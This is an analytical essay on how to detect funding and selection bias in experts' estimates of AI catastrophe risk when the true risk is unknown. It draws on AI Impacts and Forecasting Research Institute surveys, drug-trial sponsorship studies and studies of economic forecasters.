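# Detecting directional bias in AI risk research without knowing the true level of risk

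## Why bias in AI risk estimates cannot be measured directly

Researchers, forecasters and company executives regularly estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Their estimates differ widely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in 2023 who disagreed about the danger. By the end, the median member of the worried group gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. AI companies, philanthropists, governments and universities pay nearly everyone who produces these estimates, and each may gain if the public believes the risk is large, or if it believes the risk is small.

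Directional bias is a systematic tendency to state risk as higher (alarm) or lower (reassurance) than the evidence warrants. In drug research, analysts measure funding bias by comparing trials funded by a drug's maker with trials of the same drug funded by others, all of which recorded outcomes in real patients. There are no comparable outcomes for an AI catastrophe, which would be a single event that has not happened and might leave nobody to check the estimates.

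Waiting would not help much either. Suppose 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. A forecaster who put the risk at 2% gave that outcome a probability of 98%, and one who put it at 10% gave it 90%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.09 to 1. Researchers lack the ground truth, the correct answer against which to score an estimate, so they have turned to substitutes, such as comparing groups of experts, scoring their shorter-range forecasts and checking whether their probabilities are consistent with each other. How useful any substitute can be depends on what information the ground truth would have provided.

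### Bias, noise and information

Two estimates can differ without either being biased. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a fair coin that a researcher tosses twice while forecasters state the probability of two heads. With no further knowledge, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after a tail and 50% after a head, which averages 25% over many rounds. This variation comes from information and tracks the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time is biased and will say 36% every round. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first will also swing between 0% and 50% and average 25%, but these swings are noise because they have no connection with the outcome.

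Telling information from noise takes many rounds of forecasts with known outcomes, because the two differ only in whether they make forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. Satopää and colleagues call separating noise from bias "difficult, arguably impossible" for a single event.

Honest disagreement is harder to classify. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study and the worried group 31. Participants could summarise each other's arguments well, but their views hardly converged. Neither starting point is evidence of a motive. But if the evidence supports only one answer, at least one of the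 groups is still wrong in a consistent direction, which is bias in the statistical sense and does not imply dishonesty.

### What a comparison of groups can identify

A simple model makes the difficulty exact. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On this scale independent pieces of evidence add up, and small probabilities become comparable: going from 0.1% to 1% is a change of less than one percentage point, yet it multiplies the odds about tenfold. With every term in log-odds, the model reads:

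stated estimate = truth + shared bias + group bias + noise

"Truth" here means the probability that the evidence warrants, not whether the event eventually happens. Shared bias is error that pushes every group's estimates in the same direction, such as from a habit of thought common to everyone who studies the subject. Group bias is error specific to people with a particular employer, funder or financial stake. Noise is random individual error, which shrinks towards zero when averaged over many people.

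Now take two large groups, A and B, and leave out the noise:

average of A = truth + shared bias + bias of A

average of B = truth + shared bias + bias of B

average of B − average of A = bias of B − bias of A

Subtracting one group's average estimate from the other's cancels the true level of risk and the bias the groups share, leaving only the relative bias, which is the difference between the two groups' biases. A larger survey would measure that difference more precisely but would add no information about the true risk or the shared bias, because raising the first by any amount and lowering the second by the same amount leaves every estimate unchanged.

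Suppose group A estimates the risk at 2% and group B at 10%. In natural log-odds, these estimates are −3.89 and −2.20, a gap of about 1.7. The table gives each group's total error, shared bias plus group bias, under three assumptions about the true risk.

| True probability | Error of the group that says 2% | Error of the group that says 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.70 | +2.40 | 1.7 |
| 5% | −0.95 | +0.75 | 1.7 |
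| 20% | −2.51 | −0.81 | 1.7 |

If the true risk is 1%, both groups overestimate it. If it is 5%, one group's estimate is too low and the other's is too high, by similar amounts. If it is 20%, both estimates are too low, and the group with the higher one is closer. The survey data are the same in all three cases. The gap between 20% and 0.12% in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues is 5.3 on this scale, about three times as wide, but it is no more useful for determining the true risk.

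Election pollsters have faced this problem for decades. In *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, Jackman analysed 66 polls by five organisations before the 2004 Australian federal election, allowing each organisation a "house effect", or typical lean. He points out that knowing each poll's bias would be equivalent to knowing the true level of support. He therefore waited for the election and used the result to estimate the house effects. In a version written before the vote, he had to assume that the polls were right on average, and the result did not support that assumption. Much like the model above, *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) splits polling error into one term for each pollster's lean and another for the error common to all pollsters in an election. Estimating the common term also requires past election results.

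Averaging estimates does not remove a bias they share. Jackman notes that pooling polls biased in the same direction produces more confidence in a wrong number, and the same would hold for pooling the opinions of AI experts who share an error.

### Influence, selection and different evidence

Even the relative bias is hard to interpret. Surveys have compared estimates by employer, so suppose the 2% comes from a company's staff and the 10% from people outside it. Money may have changed what the staff believe or what they are willing to say. There may also be a selection effect, if people who already thought the risk was low were more likely to take the jobs. Or the staff may have seen different evidence, in which case the "truth" term differs between the groups and doesn't cancel, so the gap reflects differences in both bias and knowledge.

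Medical researchers have had the best chance to separate these causes. They usually compare industry-funded trials with others in the same field. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 Cochrane review that combined 75 such studies, covering more than 8,000 trials. Such comparisons cannot rule out selection, since companies may pay to test their better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, therefore looked at psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor was more effective than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that only Wyeth funded, but in one of the three with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

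Oostrom also found real selection effects, since companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors. Most of the sponsorship effect arose because trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Funding can therefore bias a literature without changing any researcher's mind. AI risk research has no equivalent to testing the same pair of drugs under different sponsors.

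The blogger Scott Alexander defends the argument from selection in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He observes that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. This is good evidence that his stake in Anthropic did not create his belief in those dangers. It is weaker evidence that the stake has no effect now, because a stake can sustain a belief that would otherwise have faded.

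Selection can skew a literature even when everyone involved is sincere. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on philosophers who take AI industry money, describes how a company can fund scholars who already hold views convenient to it. Their work then becomes more visible, while contrary work languishes. To separate this selection effect from funding's influence on individual scholars, a study needs to follow the same people as their funding changes.

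*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control much of the data that outside scientists would need to study their products. An engineer who has spent months with an unreleased model may therefore have evidence that justifies a risk estimate outsiders find oddly high or low.

### Who gains from alarm and who from reassurance

AI companies are usually suspected of playing down risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in denying risks and delaying action, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) says companies may avoid studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. CNN (2026) reported that some departing AI staff accused their employers of moving too fast and downplaying AI's shortcomings. Four people told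 Wired, whose report appears in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the scope of its economic research team. According to Gizmodo, Tom Cunningham, a researcher who left, had written internally that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm. The sources other than Cunningham are anonymous, and the dispute concerned jobs and the economy rather than catastrophe, so it is evidence of a motive more than of bias in risk estimates.

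Companies can also gain from alarm. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, both considering very large stock-market flotations, benefit from warnings of extinction because a technology powerful enough to end civilisation should also be able to handle routine office work. Alexander lists this motive along with two others that critics allege, distraction from present harms and "regulatory capture", meaning rules that leave the field to a few large firms. He rejects all three, partly because experts outside the companies are just as worried. But Serazio's claim does not require insincerity, since, as he acknowledges, a sincere warning can still help the share price. He does not measure whether investors respond that way.

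*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) similarly describes how reporting results with too much certainty can make a company look more credible, while reporting them with too much uncertainty can protect its interests.

Safety nonprofits have the opposite reputation because an organisation that exists to prevent catastrophe would struggle to raise money if the danger turned out to be negligible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends philanthropic funding for a body that would monitor AI companies, but warns that philanthropists in this field have their own assumptions about the nature and timing of AI risk, which could shape what the body looks for. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that one funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), provides roughly 30 to 40% of all tracked spending on AI safety research.

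But the same essay also gives reasons to expect bias toward reassurance. Jaan Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which grades AI companies on safety, and he led an early investment round in Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, can test unreleased ones only with the companies' permission. These ties have not always led to favorable verdicts, since SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's grade three times.

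Academics may depend on industry grants, but *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that philosophers are professionally rewarded for criticising AI, because journals and grant committees favour papers that find something wrong with it. Much of that criticism concerns surveillance, bias or unemployment, so this preference need not raise anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. It could even lower the estimates of scholars who regard talk of extinction as a distraction from those harms.

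Investors and founders mostly stand to lose from regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* found that a 2024 paper on AI policy did not disclose the commercial ties of five of its seventeen authors, including a Meta vice president and co-founders of several AI firms. But Serazio's argument also applies to investors, because they profit when buyers think the product is powerful.

Governments also have incentives in both directions. A government that believes it is in a race has a reason to prefer reassuring risk estimates, while an agency that wants new powers or a larger budget has a reason to prefer alarming ones. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) describes a survey about how officials weigh the danger of losing control of advanced AI against the strategic need to deploy it.

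With incentives like these, almost any survey result can be explained by some financial motive. A critic can attribute low estimates from company staff to the company's wish to seem safe and high estimates to its wish to seem powerful, so neither result tests whether money biases the estimates. Researchers testing for funding bias must therefore specify, before anyone looks at the data, whose estimates they expect to be biased, what is being estimated, and in which direction. For example, they might predict that employees with company shares will give a lower probability than comparable employees without shares that their own company's models will cause a catastrophe. The prediction needs to specify the company's own models because a company could profit from the belief that AI in general is dangerous but its own models are safe. If the result is the opposite of what they predicted, the prediction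 has failed, and they may not switch to the other motive to explain the result as funding bias.

### Who funds the forecasting studies

The organisations that collect these estimates also have funders. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that has run several of the main studies, carried out the project by Rosenberg and colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that the research would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy's support. They also thank Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for commenting on the report. Open Philanthropy recorded a $150,000 grant for the project under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Under the same programme, it recommended $1,071,000 for the institute to create a panel of AI experts who would forecast the technology's progress and effects. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research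 Institute — General Support* (2025) lists a further $10,080,000 over three years.

None of this shows that the results lean towards alarm. Rosenberg and colleagues disclosed the funding on the first page and gave the sceptics' 0.12% as much prominence as the other group's 20%. How they recruited participants matters more than the funding. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier, mostly geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The worried group consisted of specialists referred by Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. This suited a study of why two camps disagree, but it means that the 20% comes from people chosen for their concern, partly through the funder's contacts, and should not be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general.

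## Comparing risk estimates by employer and funder

The simplest way to look for bias without knowing the true level of risk is to ask many experts for a risk estimate and their affiliation, then check whether company staff answer differently from academics. The surveys that allow this comparison have mostly found little difference. But where response rates are known, 83 to 90% of the people invited did not reply, and none of the surveys reports risk estimates by research funder or shareholding.

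### The regression and its controls

A plain comparison of averages can mislead. If companies employ younger people than universities do, and younger people worry more, a gap will appear that has nothing to do with the employer. Analysts usually deal with this through regression, which estimates the difference between company staff and academics who are alike in other recorded respects:

log-odds of stated risk = baseline + b × (works for an AI company) + effects of seniority, subfield, country and familiarity with the arguments + individual error

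b is the gap that remains after these adjustments. If b is −0.5, company staff give odds about 40% lower than comparable academics, so an academic's 5% corresponds to roughly 3% from a company employee. An answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a small number. If 10% of company staff and 5% of academics answer 0%, replacing those answers with 0.001% instead of 0.1% lowers b by 0.23, almost half the size of the effect in the example.

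It is safe to control for things the employer could not have changed, such as the country where someone took a first degree or the year they began a doctorate. Controlling for familiarity with the arguments about catastrophic risk is less safe, because the employer may have changed it. Suppose 70% of a company's staff know the arguments well, against 30% of academics, and that in both groups the people who know them give estimates one unit higher in log-odds. The raw gap between the groups is 0.4, and it vanishes once familiarity enters the regression. If the company taught its staff the arguments, controlling for familiarity removes a real effect of working there. If the staff already knew them when they applied, the gap came from selection and should be removed. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by surveying people only once.

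Controlling for subfield raises the same problem because employers assign people to projects. Controlling for seniority does too if companies promote people who share the company's outlook. Analysts can at least report b with and without the doubtful controls. Asking respondents what they believed before they took the job would help more.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that among 111 AI experts, those who knew more about "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read it, which could produce the same correlation.

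### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest body of evidence comes from the 2022 and 2023 surveys by AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In 2022 the team contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 (17%) responded. In 2023 it contacted everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading venues. Of the 18,459 researchers with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

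In 2023, company staff and academics both gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform people at every task. Both groups also gave a median of 5% when they were asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Company staff gave a slightly higher probability to an extremely good outcome, 12.75% compared with 10% for academics.

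Equal medians are stronger evidence against a large gap between groups than against a moderate one, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose that 40% of one group answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5% and 40% answer above it, while in another group the shares are 49%, 20% and 31%. Both medians are 5%, although the share answering above 5% differs by nine points. A regression on the individual answers would be more sensitive, and anyone could run one because the team has published its anonymised data.

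Estimates differed more by where respondents had studied than by where they worked. On the extinction questions, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those from North America or Europe. If companies and universities recruit from different regions, a comparison that ignores country could create or hide a gap between sectors. Respondents who had thought more about the subject also gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% against 5%. Grace and colleagues report a larger difference of this kind, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. These percentages are hard to reconcile with their main result, in which only 38% of all respondents gave at least 10%, so the medians are safer to use.

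### A reversal between two similar questions

An earlier analysis of the 2022 answers, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, found that a significantly larger share of academics than industry staff gave a probability of at least 5% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. But when the question was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, the share was significantly larger among industry staff.

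Extinction through loss of control is one form of extinction from AI, so nobody should think it more likely than extinction from AI in general. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. The pattern is also logically possible, because academics might see extra danger in people misusing AI, while industry staff attribute nearly all of their smaller total to loss of control. The two groups would then differ about the kind of danger, and it would be wrong to say that either leans towards alarm or reassurance in general. If an employer made its staff more relaxed about catastrophe in general, their answers to both questions should be lower.

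Chance is a more likely explanation. After data cleaning, only 149 people had answered the general question in 2022 and 162 the one about control. If 40 of the people answering a question were from industry and 100 from universities, the margin of error on the difference between the two shares would be about 18 percentage points. The analysis marks uncertainty with bars of one standard error, and two such bars can fail to overlap even when chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in six. It also compares researchers by experience, region, amount of thought and subfield on several questions, which makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance.

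The larger 2023 survey supports this reading, as the medians for the two sectors were equal. It also did not repeat the 2022 finding that researchers with North American first degrees were the most worried about a bad outcome. The North American and Asian medians for that question were equal, and the Asian median for extinction was higher. The wording of these questions also affects the answers for reasons unrelated to employers. The reversal is therefore poor evidence of bias in either sector, and one question is not enough to support an explanation based on incentives.

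### How non-response creates or hides a gap

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded to the survey and 589 who did not. Industry workers were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, the largest difference they found. This shortage alone does little to distort a comparison between sectors, because analysts can still compare the industry workers who replied with the academics who replied. But the comparison could mislead if the industry workers who replied hold different views from those who did not.

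Call people "worried" if they put the risk at 10% or more. Then:

odds of being worried among those who reply = odds among those invited × (reply rate of the worried ÷ reply rate of the unworried)

Suppose a survey team invites 4,000 academics and 1,000 company staff. Half of the academics are worried, and all academics are equally likely to reply. The table shows two possibilities for the company staff.

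| Group | Worried, of those invited | Reply rate of the worried | Reply rate of the unworried | Replies (worried and unworried) | Worried, of those who reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 50% | 15% | 15% | 300 and 300 | 50% |
| Company staff with the same views | 50% | 6% | 12% | 30 and 60 | 33% |
| Company staff who worry less | 30% | 14% | 6% | 42 and 42 | 50% |

If worried employees are less likely to reply, perhaps because they fear their employer would object, the survey results show a 17-point gap between groups with identical views. If they are more likely to reply because they are eager to be heard, a real gap of 20 points is missing from the results. Company staff would be about 62% as common among respondents as among non-respondents in the first case and 58% in the second, so the 61% that Grace and colleagues measured is consistent with either. The number of replies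 from each sector therefore does not show whether worried employees were more or less likely to reply.

By the same formula, non-response doesn't distort the comparison if it has the same effect on the odds in both sectors. If worried people are twice as likely to reply as unworried people in each sector, the odds double in both and the gap in log-odds stays the same. The survey still overstates concern in both sectors, so non-response is then a source of shared bias.

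A sponsor's name can attract or deter survey respondents. AI Impacts described its topic only as the future of AI progress and paid participants $50 to attract people with no special interest. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But the invitations linked to the earlier surveys and listed the organisers' affiliations, and many recipients would have known that AI Impacts studies the dangers of AI. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the project. A company researcher might ignore the email out of distrust for the AI safety community, or welcome it because they share its concerns.

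It would be easy to test whether the sponsor changes the gap between sectors by randomly varying the sponsor named on the invitations. In a pilot, the team used the same method to test payment, offering it to one random group and not to another, and found that it substantially raised the response rate.

### Who gets invited

Who is invited to take a survey can affect the results more than who declines to answer. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the study of existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The median is five times the AI Impacts respondents' 5%, although the summit's question covered every cause and not only AI.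 The organisers acknowledged that people who work on existential risk have mostly concluded already that it deserves their attention. Their estimates might be right, but we cannot tell from the gap how working for a safety organisation affects anyone's beliefs.

Choosing to attend an event can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event, the audience's mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. The mean among AI researchers had been 16.2%. The two questions differed somewhat in wording and answer format and were asked more than two years apart, so self-selection may not explain all of the difference. But the gap was larger than any the surveys have found between industry and academia, even though the audience had no common employer.

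The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship funded Field's study, and most of the safety researchers in it came from the fellowship. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Asked to rate the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

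Judging from the published percentages and averages, only about 14 industry staff and seven or eight safety researchers gave these answers. The difference of 0.3 between industry and academia is smaller than its standard error of about a third of a point. The differences between these two groups also had no consistent direction. Academics were more likely than industry staff to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about, and that people could always switch off a badly behaved system. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large to be due to chance in a small sample, but most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so selection can explain the gap as well as funding can.

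### What the question measures

A survey can also fail to show a gap in risk estimates because its question measures something else. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that about 3% named existential risk, and that the share was similar in academia and industry. She treats this as a corrective to media attention to extinction. The result does not conflict with the AI Impacts medians, because a person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. It suggests that company staff are no more preoccupied with extinction than academics are, but only about 126 of the 3,718 coded answers mentioned existential risk, so the comparison is based on few people.

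The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects numerical forecasts. Its first three waves, in 2025, included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute compared the professions with each other on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone. The institute concluded that the professions largely expect similar futures.

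This counts against the belief that industry staff are systematically more excited about AI than outside experts. It is weaker evidence about funding bias. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, the employers with the most at stake. A comparison of two groups of 76 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, so it would often miss smaller differences. The forecasts also concerned matters such as electricity use and driverless taxis, and a company could influence what its staff say about catastrophe without changing those forecasts.

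LEAP covered catastrophic risks in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports how likely experts think it is that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate is 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a much smaller disaster by 2050, which kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, experts gave a probability of 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. The institute's summary does not separate the experts by profession, so its earlier finding of similar views may not apply to these risks.

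Separating the forecasts by speed of progress still helps detect bias. Suppose a company employee and an academic consider only two scenarios, and agree that the risk is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slower. The employee thinks rapid progress has a 70% chance and the academic 20%, so their overall estimates are 7.6% and 3.6%. If the employee gives rapid progress a higher chance because of access to unreleased models, researchers who asked only for the overall risk would mistake different evidence for the employer's influence.

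Interviews suggest that such differences in exposure are real. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that all participants from leading AI companies described regular internal discussions about AI systems that improve AI. Academic participants had often given the possibility little thought, and described a culture that rewards scepticism after decades of unfulfilled promises. The two groups differed in culture, incentives and access to new systems, so any of the three could explain a gap between their risk estimates.

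### What employers choose to study

Employers can also influence a field by deciding which questions their staff work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss and colleagues, looked for this influence in 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability that researchers at five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias now came almost entirely from universities.

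They also searched all 9,439 papers on generative AI by these institutions for terms related to high-risk uses, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. About 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones matched. The difference was greater for misinformation, where 8 company papers and 53 academic ones matched, although the universities published just over twice as many papers overall. These counts are approximate, because a keyword search of titles and abstracts misses papers that use other words.

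If company researchers publish little on how their products mislead people, others will have less evidence of that harm and may underestimate it. The direction of any bias in estimates of catastrophic risk is less obvious. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about extinction, along with commercial motives, helped draw company research towards the behaviour of models before release. That emphasis could make catastrophic risks more prominent than everyday harms. If academics and company staff read the same literature, this influence would shift both groups' estimates together, so a regression of risk estimates on affiliation would not detect it.

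### What a gap or its absence can establish

The surveys' "academic" category does not separate people who have company grants from those who don't. Suppose company money lowers estimates by 0.5 in log-odds, whether paid as salary or as a grant, and 30% of academics receive such grants. The measured gap between sectors would then be only 0.35. A survey could avoid this by asking about current funders, past employers and shares, and could record the answers in broad bands to protect anonymity.

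If a gap remains after accounting for these problems, and both groups are answering the same question from the same evidence, at least one group must be wrong by at least half the gap. In the earlier example of groups at 2% and 10%, a warranted probability of about 4.5% would mean that each group's odds are wrong by a factor of 2.3. Any other value would make one group's error larger.

If the groups' estimates don't differ, there is no such minimum, but the groups may still share a bias. Influence and selection could also offset each other, for instance if companies attract people who worry more than average and then make them worry less.

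Opposite biases within one company can also cancel out. Suppose half the staff raise their estimates by 0.5 and the other half lower theirs by the same amount. The average will not move, but the staff's answers will be more spread out than those of academics. If individual estimates normally have a standard deviation of 1.5, the spread grows by only about 5%. Reliably detecting that increase would take about 2,800 people in each group, roughly as many as answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

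## Scoring near-term forecasts by the forecaster's affiliation

A gap between company staff and academics doesn't show which group is wrong. Forecasts about the next year or two can be checked against what happens, which shows who was wrong on those questions. If company staff expect faster progress than outsiders do, and it arrives, they probably knew something; otherwise their forecasts were too high. Economists have compared professional forecasters by employer for decades, with mixed results. AI forecasting studies have scored people by expertise and opinion but rarely by employer, and there is little evidence that people who forecast the next year accurately are also more accurate about catastrophe.

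### The procedure

An analyst first collects dated forecasts that can be checked, such as a probability that an AI system will reach a given score on a test by the end of next year. The analyst then records each forecaster's affiliation on the date of the forecast. Someone who made a forecast while at a university and joined an AI company six months later counts as an academic for that forecast. After the deadline, people who don't know who made each forecast decide whether the predicted event happened.

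The analyst also has to decide, before seeing any results, which answers count as alarming. If the question is whether a model will help novices make a biological weapon, "yes" is the alarming answer. Questions about test scores are harder to classify, because rapid progress worries people who think capable AI is dangerous but pleases investors. Counting rapid progress as alarming assumes that it means more risk, so it is safer to report the test-score questions separately.

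The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, the analyst subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast and squares the result, then averages over all questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. As *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains, the score rewards calibration, meaning events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and resolution, meaning higher probabilities for events that happen than for those that do not. Signed error uses the same subtraction without the squaring, so it shows whether a forecast was too high or too low.

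Suppose there are ten questions on which "yes" is the alarming answer, and five of the events happen. Anna gave each event a 70% chance and Ben gave each 30%.

| Forecaster | Squared error when the event happens | Squared error when it does not | Brier score | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (70%) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.29 | +0.20 |
| Ben (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.29 | −0.20 |

The Brier score equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors, here 0.04 + 0.25. Because squaring removes the sign, Anna and Ben would tie in an accuracy ranking even if she worked for a safety nonprofit and he worked for an AI company, and each errs by 20 points on average in the direction a critic would predict.

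A survey could have found the gap of 0.40 between Anna and Ben without any outcomes. The outcomes are needed to locate zero bias, which here is halfway between the two forecasters. Scoring can therefore detect a bias that all the groups share, at least on questions that have answers.

### Employers and economic forecasts

Some of the clearest evidence that forecasts follow an employer's interests comes from currency markets. Ito (1990), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, analysed two years of fortnightly yen-dollar forecasts from 44 institutions. Exporters forecast a weaker yen than the other institutions did, which would help them sell abroad, and importers forecast a stronger yen, which would make their purchases cheaper. Ito called these "wishful expectations".

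Growth forecasts gave a different result. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, start from the idea that employers pay forecasters for accuracy and also for publicity, which goes to whoever turns out to be right. Forecasters who give the same number have to share the attention. If employers cared only about accuracy, and everyone had the same information, all would publish the average expected outcome. If employers cared only about publicity, forecasters would spread out until

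n(x) = N × f(x)

where N is the number of forecasters, f(x) is the probability that growth will be x, and n(x) is the number who predict x. With 100 forecasters and a 10% chance of a recession of a given size, ten would predict that recession even though all 100 thought it unlikely. If only five did, others would gain by joining them, because they would share the prize with fewer rivals.

To test the theory, Laster and colleagues analysed 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms gave to a newsletter over twenty years. The type of employer explained less than 1% of the variation in signed deviations from the average forecast, so no industry leaned clearly towards optimism or pessimism. But employer type explained 10% of the variation in the size of the deviations. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the average by 0.82 percentage points,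 compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations, which mostly use forecasts for planning.

Ashiya (2009), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, found much the same among 53 Japanese institutions over 26 years. Forecasters at banks and securities firms were no more optimistic than those at research institutions, even though banks and securities firms benefit from growth, which could have led to wishful forecasts. The research institutions leaned towards optimism. Research institutions, which gain most from publicity, also made the most extreme forecasts. Trading companies, which use their forecasts internally, made the least extreme forecasts for the year ahead, and these were also the closest to actual growth.

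Ito could sort firms into two groups with opposite interests. Laster and colleagues acknowledge that their industries do not divide as clearly into firms that gain more or less from growth, which may be why they found no directional bias. AI companies resemble the banks more than the exporters because they can profit from both alarm and reassurance. An analyst who compares only the average forecasts of AI companies and universities could miss an effect like the one on independent forecasters, whose employers influenced how far their forecasts were from the consensus but not in which direction.

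### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions with deadlines ranging from a couple of years to the end of the century. By mid-2025, 38 had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

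The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

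Both groups were badly surprised by the results on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the outcomes on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). It also covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
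| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

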